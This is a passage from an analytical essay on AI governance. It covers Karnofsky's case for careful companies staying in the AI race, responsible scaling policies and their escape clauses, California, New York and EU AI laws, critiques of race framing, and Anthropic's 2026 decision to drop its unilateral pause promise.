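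Karnofsky thought a partial pause could still be worth having. In his view, an American law against training runs larger than those behind the best existing models would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at home and none abroad, because it would signal to other countries how serious the danger was. He thought a pause would probably be bad if it relied on executive orders that the next administration was likely to overturn. He had little confidence in either judgement.

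Karnofsky saw responsible scaling policies as a compromise many more people could accept. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is far off gives up very little by promising to pause if it appears, and someone who expects it soon can hope the promise will take effect soon. He thought the most valuable step was to agree that some conditions would justify a pause, because people could argue about the exact conditions later.

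The obvious danger is that governments will treat the companies' policies as good enough. Karnofsky wrote that these policies would not contain the risks by themselves and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter. He expected them to serve only as a minimum if there was strong political support for regulation, but otherwise he thought including a conditional pause in the industry's own standards would be a major gain. He said less about a government that wants to regulate but lets companies keep writing the standards.

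### The companies' policies

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish a responsible scaling policy (RSP). It credited the general framework to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's testing group, which later became a separate non-profit called METR. Karnofsky, whose wife was Anthropic's president, wrote in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that he had worked with METR in 2023 to define such policies and had privately encouraged companies to adopt them. His influence on these policies is therefore much better documented than his influence on the companies' decisions to build frontier models.

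OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, promised to write similar policies by an international AI summit in France in early 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

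Anthropic later claimed that its RSP had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt somewhat similar standards. The dates fit this claim, but the British government was also pressing companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023. There is more direct evidence that companies copied details from one another. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that two of its new internal reports paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its choice of which dangers to track.

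The policies also changed what at least one company did. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required it to thoroughly test any model that was notably more capable than the last one it had tested. If it couldn't show that the model was well short of a dangerous capability, it had to act as though the model had that capability, and either add stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, or restrict deployment and further scaling. Anthropic expected the security safeguards alone to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. It first applied the ASL-3 safeguards that month, to Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model could help people make weapons.

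In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to guard against. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been, but a company that writes its own standard can also adjust it just as it becomes burdensome.

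Karnofsky's sample standard concerned autonomous replication. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats this capability as a subject for research, outside the three areas in which a dangerous result triggers safeguards (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI). Anthropic listed it among capabilities that might need a threshold later. So the companies accepted the form of Karnofsky's standard, but two of the most important ones left out autonomous replication. That capability is closer to the minefield's danger of misaligned AI than help with weapons is.

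The tests also remained weak. In the Carnegie paper, Karnofsky described an ideal experiment for one danger, in which people without expertise try to make and release a chemical or biological weapon with an AI model's help. That experiment would be too dangerous to run. Researchers could give people similar laboratory tasks with harmless materials, but that is slow and expensive, so most companies instead asked the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on such questions probably can't replace an expert, but one that does well may still be unable to guide a novice through the real work, so the tests become less informative as models improve.

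### Escape clauses

Karnofsky's Carnegie paper is about promises of the form "if a model can do X, the developer must have protections Y", with a delay if the protections aren't ready. He recognised that responsible companies might keep such promises while irresponsible ones rushed ahead. To reduce this problem, he suggested that early voluntary promises could include an escape clause, which might let a company stop keeping its promises if a developer without them was "close to building more capable models than ours". He hoped nobody would need the clause soon, because the companies likely to build the next generation of leading models had mostly shown interest in such promises.

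Anthropic had already written in its first RSP that it might loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency where a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling up recklessly. IAPS, a think tank that compared the policy with British government guidance, pointed out that the RSP mentioned contact with governments only in this narrow case. IAPS recommended that companies say in detail when they would alert the authorities to a risk.

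By April 2025, all three leading companies had a broader clause. OpenAI's applies to two capability levels: High, which significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and Critical, which creates a new kind of threat.

| Text | What triggers the clause | What the company must then disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's short example, 2024 | A developer without such promises is close to building more capable models | Nothing |
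| METR's longer version, which Karnofsky quoted | There is strong reason to think that others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models, and the company has tried everything else | That its scaling is no longer safe, to its employees, its board and state authorities |
| Anthropic's RSP, 2025 | Another developer reaches a dangerous capability, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | The overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems |
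| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | That it is changing its safeguards, with evidence that they are still stronger than the rival's |

Google DeepMind's first framework also gave the company a choice if a model became dangerous before the protections were ready. It would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". Under the 2025 version, whether the company adopted the protocols could depend on what others did. This is the loosest of the clauses, because almost any rival's failure to adopt them could trigger it. Google DeepMind had a sensible reason for the condition, since some protections do little for society unless everyone adopts them.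 If one company guards its weights extremely well but thieves can steal an equally capable model from another, the first company's effort achieves much less.

The clauses also differ in how much a company has to know before using them. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has built or released the system. Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival was on track to pass a threshold soon. Such forecasts are unreliable when companies keep their best models private, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

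Anthropic justified its clause by arguing that in such a situation "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This makes sense for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one poorly safeguarded AI model, so a second makes little difference. It makes much less sense for misalignment, because each powerful system is another chance for something to go wrong. If a rival's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic adds an independent system with the same risk, the total rises to 19 per cent. The case for the escape clauses is therefore stronger for the dangers covered by the companies' tests than for misalignment, the danger in the minefield picture.

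OpenAI attached more conditions than the others. It can lower its safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and the safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". The next day, Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism.

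The conditions stop OpenAI from matching a careless rival, but they allow it to lower its safeguards most of the way to the rival's level. If several companies had the same clause, each could stay slightly above the least careful developer, and all would end up well below where they started. OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the existing risk from other companies' models in their ordinary decisions about whether a system's safeguards are good enough. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a release without OpenAI using the clause or having to announce its use.

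An escape clause can be written in good faith. In the middle range of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm gains by slowing down only if it expects its rival to do the same, so "I will be careful as long as you are" may be the most that any firm can credibly offer. This offer works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing and trust one another to use the clause only as a last resort. METR's wording comes closest to this, since a company using the clause would have to call the situation dire, admit that its own scaling was unsafe, and work with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, including itself.

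Public disclosure is a disadvantage in a race, because a company that announces it is lowering its safeguards also tells its competitors that it is about to speed up. But silence is worse for everyone outside the industry, who would go on relying on a promise that no longer holds. Anthropic also promised that, if it used its clause, it would put significant effort into persuading the United States government to regulate. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause alone, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors", a subject that a footnote had covered the year before.

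### What became law

In September 2024, Karnofsky expected one or two more years of voluntary promises, followed by formal industry standards and outside audits. He thought governments might be able to base regulations on the results by about September 2026. His timing was roughly right, although the laws require less than he had hoped.

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the most ambitious early attempt, in the month the Carnegie paper appeared. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. In September 2025, California passed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

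SB 53 makes the companies' promises legally binding but lets the companies decide most of what they promise. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so an escape clause remains lawful as long as the company uses it openly. The companies' own standards thus make up most of the regulation, a possibility that Karnofsky did not discuss in 2023.

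New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and comes into force on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois has also added a law, SB 315. These state laws apply to every large developer that does business in the state, which partly addresses the worry about slowing only careful developers. They do much more to make companies disclose their practices than to bring careless developers up to the standard of careful ones.

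The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers apply to all such companies, so none can escape them by pointing to a careless competitor.

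Companies can show that they comply with the law by following a code of practice. Those that follow it adopt a safety framework with risk limits set in advance, much as they do under their own policies. According to Fortune, some members of the European Parliament complained that the draft code had made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in the same month. Meta refused to sign the finished code in July 2025, so the pressure on holdouts that Karnofsky had hoped for was not enough to sway one of the richest companies in the industry. The law still applies to Meta, which now has to show by other means that it complies.

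Enforcement across borders hardly exists. No treaty obliges countries to stop dangerous AI projects, no international body can inspect one without permission, and no government has publicly used sanctions or force to make a foreign developer meet a safety standard. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. The European Union can act against a foreign company that wants European customers, but its AI Act doesn't cover military systems or a model that a developer keeps for itself outside Europe.

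## The charge that the picture excused racing, 2022 to 2025

Karnofsky hoped that safety standards would eventually bind every developer. Until then, his picture gave a company that feared AI a reason to keep building it. Critics soon charged that this reason was too convenient. Some pointed out that any company could give the same reason. Others thought the race was less inevitable than he supposed, or that talk of a race was helping to cause one.

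### Every company can think it is the careful one

In early 2023 Karnofsky published *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a story of things going wrong followed by some ways they might go better. In one, a company months ahead of its competitors puts its money, AI systems and best people into safety research, and publishes the results for everyone to use.

A reader asked how such a company would know when to start. To get ahead, it has to put capabilities first for a long time, and then at some point "hit the pause button". The reader also feared that every company building AGI would believe it could be the careful one, and would use this belief as one more justification for carrying on.

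History gives that fear some support. In May 2015, in an email that a later lawsuit made public, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that year. Five years later, some of its staff left to found Anthropic, partly because they doubted OpenAI's commitment to safety. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI. Each founder may have been sincere, but the number of companies in the race kept growing. But Altman sent his email seven years before Karnofsky's essay, so people didn't need Karnofsky's picture to reason this way.

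One reason to expect a careful company to stop too late is that pausing uses up its lead. If it is six months ahead and loses a month of its lead for every month it pauses, it can pause for six months before the lead is gone. If it uses those months while its models are fairly harmless, it will have none left when they become dangerous. Waiting therefore looks better at almost every moment until the danger is obvious, but one of Karnofsky's premises was that the danger might never be obvious.

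Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern. He replied that people who constantly think about the risks should, in theory, be able to decide reasonably when to pause. In practice, he thought there was a lot to do beforehand to make a pause more likely, and he pointed to safety standards and his advice for AI companies.

His appeal to preparation is much more convincing than his appeal to good judgement. People who run an AI company think constantly about its competitors as well as its risks. If they have agreed in advance what they will do after a certain test result, their decision depends less on how they feel about their rivals at the time. The safety policies that companies adopted from September 2023 were an attempt at this. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had added safeguards to a model because of its policy, but no leading developer had announced that it had stopped training one. That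 could mean that no model was dangerous enough, or that the policies were too easy to satisfy.

### What investors and staff will accept

A reader of *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* made a different objection in 2023, arguing that a careful company will struggle to attract the investors and talented staff it needs if it says too loudly that everyone should slow down until AI is provably safe. The reader argued that such a company therefore gives up one safety principle after another and ends up working against a slowdown, while its presence makes everyone else feel more strongly that they are in a race.

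The reader thought the companies' approach to regulation already showed this. In most other industries, a company has to prove that a potentially dangerous product is safe. AI companies wanted to wait for a test to show danger before anyone considered what to do. They also talked about slowing down as something for the distant future, although the reader said most of their staff expected very powerful AI within five years.

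Karnofsky replied that it was far from obvious that an AI company had to oppose regulation. A rule that applies to every company doesn't necessarily hurt any of them, and large companies in other industries have supported rules that slowed everyone down. As he understood it, AI companies wanted to slow down at a certain level of capability, whenever that came. The reader answered that smaller developers would use any slowdown to catch up, so no rule could affect everyone equally without drastic controls. Karnofsky accepted that rules never affect everyone equally, but said big companies had supported them anyway.

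The companies' later behaviour gives each of them some support. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, including removing the state's power to penalise a company before any harm had occurred, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic supported California's SB 53, and its chief executive publicly opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. A careful company can therefore support rules that its rivals resist, but neither Californian bill limited how fast companies could make AI more capable. The reader had predicted resistance to any rule that substantially slowed a company's progress, and no legislature came close enough to passing such a rule to test that prediction.

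Karnofsky had shared some of the reader's worry. He told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that a few years earlier he hadn't been sure a company could compete at the frontier and still put safety first. He had thought Anthropic might have to choose between becoming irrelevant and acting just like everyone else. By 2025, six months after joining the company, he thought it was managing to compete while putting safety first, but he said this might not last.

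He described three ways in which such a company could reduce risk. It could make safety measures so cheap that other companies copy them. It could attract better staff by being responsible, which would push its competitors to become more responsible. And it could tell the world what it learned from its own models, whatever its competitors did.

Karnofsky took the idea of cheap measures partly from Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Campaigners it funded asked companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, and the companies often agreed after very little protest because the change was cheap. He thought that about half the pledges, maybe more, had been kept. Campaigners who wanted governments to ban factory farming had a much harder time.

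This is a good answer to someone who thinks a competitive company can't do anything useful for safety. But it mostly doesn't address the reader's objection, because slowing down is the safety measure that competitors are least likely to find easy to adopt. Karnofsky accepted this limit, saying in the same interview that he saw no way to reach a really low level of risk without government policy, because reaching it would require getting out of the race and making everyone follow the same rules.

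### Whether slowing down was an option

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts complained that people who feared extinction had spent well over a decade trying to design a perfectly good, godlike machine, but thought it absurdly ambitious to ask lots of people not to build a dangerous one. Grace had no strong view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI was wise, but thought the first guess should be "probably". Grace also argued that people should be as willing to attempt something hard to slow AI as they were to design a good machine.

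Grace argued that restraint is fairly ordinary. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists organised their own moratorium on some early genetic engineering. Countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. Chinese authorities imprisoned a man who had edited the genes of babies there.

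People can also cooperate without a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. Grace pointed out that the whole world avoids eating sand because hardly anyone thinks it would be good for them. If building a certain kind of AI would probably kill the people who built it, spreading good information might do much to keep people from building it.

To test the idea that a developer has to race because others are racing, Grace used a simple game. Two players each choose whether to build AI, which costs one unit. If only one builds, it takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is some chance of a catastrophe that costs both players ten units. These are the average payoffs for one player:

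| Chance of catastrophe if anyone builds | Build, rival doesn't | Neither builds | Both build | Don't build, rival does | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 0 | −1 | −10 | Always build |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Do what the rival does |
| 100% | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 | Never build |

This is an ordinary arms race if there is no chance of catastrophe, but if catastrophe is certain, neither player has a reason to build, even if its rival does. With these payoffs, a player whose rival holds back should also hold back whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 45 per cent. If the rival is going to build anyway, the player should build too unless the chance is above 90 per cent.

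Grace invented these numbers, and some of the game's assumptions favour building. It assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, which is the highest possible enmity in the 2013 race model. It also assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If each system carried its own separate risk, a player facing a determined rival should stop building at a risk of about 68 per cent instead of 90. The game is still useful because it shows how much the decision to build depends on whether the rival would hold back too.

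Grace also described a more detailed model in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the same chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts no effort into safety and is somewhat more likely to handle success badly. If the first player puts all its effort into safety, its chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to zero. But half the benefit of its safety work also reaches the rival, and this outweighs the lost chance of winning, so the first player does best by going as slowly as possible. Grace called the models flawed and claimed only that the right speed depends on many things people don't know.

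Grace made the case to a wider audience in a 2023 essay for Time. It compared AI to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob". This reasoning is very close to the case for a careful company. Every extra runner also puts more strain on the ice, a danger that the minefield picture leaves out, because mines stay where they are however many people cross. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) describes cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

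The Time essay also distinguished companies' interests from everyone else's. Researchers and investors who hope for fame or money care a great deal whether Meta beats Microsoft, which may not matter to most people. They therefore have a reason to describe AI as a race, and Grace thought other people should be wary of letting them decide.

Karnofsky's best reply is that incautious developers will race anyway. He said in 2023 that it didn't seem feasible for the world to clamp down on AI development unconditionally. The open letter that Musk signed was a small test of this. It asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer publicly agreed to stop. Commercial interest in AI was also much greater than it had ever been in human cloning, so the history of other technologies may make restraint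 look easier than it is. But the letter was voluntary and had no government behind it, so it doesn't show what a serious attempt would achieve.

Karnofsky and Grace were closer than the titles of their essays suggest. Karnofsky favoured requiring developers to stop unless they could show that a system was safe. Grace's definition of slowing down explicitly included halting some kinds of work until people could be confident it was safe. They differed mostly on timing. Grace wanted people to consider slowing AI immediately, while Karnofsky put most of his effort into rules that would take effect later.

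### Whether talk of a race creates one

Nearly five years before the minefield essay, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the dangers of an AI race from the dangers of describing AI development as a race. They warned that the description alone could encourage people to neglect safety or make conflict more likely, and looked for ways to talk about AI that would encourage collaboration. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, applied this concern to China, arguing that leading AI companies and their investors increasingly described AI as a contest between countries, which helped win government support but also gave China a reason to join a risky race.

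Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in 2025, calling the story of a race between America and China for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), which draws on a paper he co-wrote with the article's author, collects evidence for his claim. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only cautiously, as something to explore.

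American companies, meanwhile, used the race with China to argue for the policies and money they wanted. An investment firm paid for a website that claimed SB 1047 would let China take the lead in AI. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan and used the rivalry to support every proposal. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

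One person's remark is slight evidence that talk of a race also affects the other side. The administration published its plan, which opened by declaring a race for global dominance, during an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules, which is the mechanism Ó hÉigeartaigh feared.

Karnofsky's own version is open to this criticism in a limited way. He had warned in 2021 that people would pay too much attention to beating the wrong people and too little to avoiding a shared disaster, and companies used the threat from China long before he wrote about a minefield. However, his advice that careful actors should stay ahead is easy to translate into the advice that America should stay ahead. In 2024 Dario Amodei proposed that allied countries develop AI quickly and limit their rivals' access to advanced chips.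 Transformer also lists research groups funded by Open Philanthropy among those that shaped a similar policy under President Biden. (The organisation that Karnofsky co-founded is now Transformer's main funder too.)

One reply is that competition exists whether or not anyone talks about it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that race rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small number of researchers and China announcing ambitious goals. American alarm also came after China's 2017 AI plan. Nobody can observe a world in which people talked about AI differently, so it is hard to say how much of the race the talk has caused. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, so years of race talk had not made cooperation impossible.

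Grace suggested asking who "we" are in such arguments. If America would accept strict rules but can't because China would race ahead, America may have no good options, but China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

### Karnofsky's changing account of the other developers

The replies to all four objections depend on what the other developers want, and Karnofsky's account of this changed. In the minefield essay of December 2022, companies A and B would both love to go slowly, and each hurries only because it fears the other. If A believes this about B, leaving the race could be one of the most useful things A can do, because B would no longer have a reason to hurry. Agreeing to slow down together might be even better, but either would help as long as no careless third company is close behind.

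By June 2023 his picture had changed. In the Playbook, he answered the charge of "being part of the problem" by arguing that most developers didn't share the worry and wouldn't change course just because worried people did. He specifically denied that they were reluctant people forced to compete.

On this account, a company that leaves the race mainly removes its own contribution to the speed of AI. Karnofsky asked critics to judge the case for staying on its merits rather than dismiss it as participation in something bad. Judged that way, the case could fail if the company's contribution turns out to be large.

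In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that the race wasn't a coordination failure. He said some developers might happily accept a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world for a 10 per cent chance of building the most successful business in history. If Anthropic dropped out, he expected its rivals to be delighted, because they could recruit more easily and would have a better chance of winning. Even if everyone who shared his fears left the industry, he thought AI progress would slow only slightly, because others would take the investment and much of the talent. He wanted AI to progress more slowly, but thought such an exit would do more harm than good.

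He agreed that people shouldn't do things that would be bad if everyone like them did the same, and gave littering as an example. But he didn't think that rule applied when most of the people causing the problem were nothing like him. He said that someone in the wilderness who tries to kill the tigers attacking them hasn't betrayed anybody.

The tiger comparison doesn't fit very well, because killing a tiger removes a danger, while building a powerful AI system doesn't remove anyone else's system and may itself cause the disaster. A careful company makes people safer by competing only if it also uses its position to do something more, such as giving away safety methods or persuading governments to act.

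Wiblin suggested that the older picture might have been right from 2019 to 2021, before companies that didn't share the worry joined the race. Karnofsky partly agreed, but he expected that even ten years earlier a mass departure would have caused only a moderate slowdown. He also thought the slowdown would have been less valuable then, because people didn't know what to do with the extra time.

Wiblin also wondered whether the leaders of other companies were privately more worried than they admitted. Karnofsky thought he was reasonably well placed to know, and didn't believe many were. He said he would be very surprised if Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China were, and embarrassed if everyone turned out to have secretly wanted to slow down.

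Companies were first advised that leaving might let a rival slow down, then that leaving had a small benefit to weigh against the costs, and finally that leaving would please their rivals. Changes in the industry during those years explain part of the shift. But each new version made it easier to justify staying, and by the last one Karnofsky worked at Anthropic. His claims about what other people secretly want are also particularly hard for outsiders to check.

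### What hurried ChatGPT

How much a careful company speeds up AI is a little easier to investigate. In the 2025 interview Karnofsky said many people thought Anthropic had the best AI models in the world. A company that good at building AI could easily have pushed its rivals to work faster, and the history of Claude and ChatGPT suggests that it did so before it had released anything. Some of this history comes from company documents and some from people's memories:

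| Date | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trained Claude and kept it for research | Company statement from March 2023 |
| Mid-November 2022 | OpenAI's leaders told staff to release a chatbot within weeks | Press reports based on unnamed sources |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Company announcement |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI announced GPT-4, and Anthropic opened Claude to business customers | Company announcements |
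| 4 March 2024 | Anthropic released Claude 3 and claimed that it beat its rivals on most common tests | Company announcement |

Anthropic could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT and didn't. It said only after ChatGPT's success that it hadn't wanted to speed up the field, but it did give up a chance to be first. This is some of the best evidence that a careful company can make a significant sacrifice.

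Anthropic's restraint may not have achieved much. In February 2023 the New York Times reported that some of OpenAI's leaders had worried that rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and had hoped that an early release would bring in useful feedback. The Atlantic reported that November that word of a chatbot at Anthropic had spread within OpenAI shortly before the leaders ordered the release. If these accounts are right, a model that Anthropic had held back helped to hurry the release that started the commercial race. But the sources were describing other people's motives, and Anthropic wasn't the only rival OpenAI had to worry about.

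The reader who thought careful companies become a force against slowing down also guessed that, over about nine months, Anthropic's existence had brought forward, or soon would bring forward, two significant product features and three to five months of AI progress. The reader thought this was mostly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have. Investment, talent and AI's own help with research might then make the effect larger.

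Karnofsky thought it was a big leap to conclude that releasing ChatGPT earlier would make transformative AI arrive earlier. In his view, research would have continued even if ChatGPT had come out later, and the main developers already had enough money to go at nearly full speed. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it appeared. A later ChatGPT would also have delayed policymakers' attention, which matters to anyone who hopes for regulation. He didn't see how making a series of events happen three months earlier could make the last one happen more than three months earlier.

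That last point is right if the same events happen in the same order, only earlier, but wrong if the early release attracts investors or companies that would otherwise have stayed out, because then more people work on the later steps. Neither of them had the evidence to settle this, and both the numbers and the doubts were guesses about a world without Anthropic.

In the same exchange, Karnofsky conceded that in mid-2022 he had been considerably more negative about a successful, careful company, because he worried about this kind of acceleration. By 2023 ChatGPT was already out, and he thought a careful company could do much less additional harm, though he remained ambivalent.

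### Claude 3 and the understanding about the frontier

Karnofsky expected a careful company to have little effect on the speed of AI development, mainly because it could avoid releasing the most advanced model. Anthropic's release of Claude 3, nine months after the Playbook, tested this expectation. The company presented the largest version, Opus, as better than its peers on most of the common tests. Later that month, Opus narrowly took first place in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which of two anonymous answers people prefer.

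Some people then accused Anthropic of breaking an understanding. They recalled its leaders assuring people, including at least one early investor, that the company wouldn't meaningfully advance the frontier with a release. No published document from the time contains that promise. In March 2023 Anthropic had written only that it would generally keep its capabilities research private and aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. After a private conversation about strategy, people can easily disagree about whether a stated plan was a promise.

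Claude 3 also may not have advanced the frontier by much. Anthropic mainly compared it with the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and noted that others had reported higher scores for a newer version. OpenAI probably had better models that it hadn't released, so competitors may not have learned much from a small lead over public products.

From March 2024, the company that best fitted Karnofsky's description was at least level with its competitors. Whether or not anyone broke a promise, the argument for a careful company could no longer rely on that company being behind the others.

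### Adding acceleration to the calculation

The earlier example of when to deploy a risky system left out this effect. In that example, deploying a system with a 5 per cent risk halved the rivals' 16 per cent risk, for a total risk of 12.6 per cent.

Now suppose the company's presence in the race makes its rivals hurry, which raises their risk from 16 to 24 per cent before the company's system halves it to 12. The total is

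1 − (0.95 × 0.88) = 16.4%.

This is slightly more than the 16 per cent risk the world would have faced without the company, so the case for staying fails, even though the company was right about its own system and halved the danger from everyone else's. Staying would break even at a rivals' risk of about 23.2 per cent.

The answer can change once the race has sped up. If the company leaves, the investors and competitors it helped attract may stay. Suppose its departure would lower the rivals' risk only from 24 to 20 per cent. The total risk would then be 20 per cent if the company left and 16.4 per cent if it stayed, so it should stay, even though it would have been slightly better if it had never existed. Karnofsky's change of mind between mid-2022 and 2023 follows much the same logic.

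This is why the charge of excusing the race is so hard to answer. The more lasting damage a company has done by speeding up its rivals, the better its reasons for staying can look. Someone thinking of founding another careful company can't use this reasoning and has to compare 16.4 per cent with 16, because the acceleration the new company would cause hasn't happened yet.

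## Anthropic withdraws its promise of a unilateral pause, February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It argued, much as Karnofsky had in 2022, that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the lead to careless ones. Anthropic used this argument to loosen a safety promise it had already made, so the decision is a good test of how much the argument can justify.

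### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's September 2023 policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each stricter than the one before. A model that passed a dangerous capability threshold needed the next level, and if the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to wait. PC Gamer, in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, quoted the original wording, which said the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. The May 2025 version was more direct, describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

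Anthropic had left the levels from ASL-4 upwards largely undefined, so nobody could say what this promise would eventually require. In 2023 it had said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The forum post *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

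The same revision had weakened the rule on autonomous replication, the ability used in Karnofsky's sample standard. This ability had automatically triggered stricter safeguards, but after the revision it was a reason to do more testing instead. Attentive readers therefore had some warning that Anthropic would change particular promises. But until 2026, every revision had kept the general promise not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

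### What version 3.0 promises instead

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe reliably low. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the second list unilaterally.

For models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's list of its own plans nearly matches its list of recommendations for developers, because it is keeping its ASL-3 protections. The lists differ more for more capable models. Once AI can dramatically speed up research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even users backed by the most powerful states couldn't use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. That would probably take Security Level 4, a standard from the think tank RAND for protecting model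 weights against thieves with that backing. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to attempt ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, and publish what it finds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, noted that the old policy had presented this kind of security as something Anthropic would do itself.

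Two new kinds of document are meant to make up for the lost promise. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals and grades its own progress, but it doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around the model's weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that the company set this goal in February 2026, with a target date of January 2027, and met it in October. That is a good sign, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

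In Risk Reports, published every three to six months, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It may argue partly from marginal risk, meaning that rivals would create much of the danger anyway. This was once an escape clause and is now in effect an ordinary argument, though Anthropic must also describe the competition and what it has done to press for regulation when it uses it. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing directors.

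An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. It promises a delay in only two of them:

| What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
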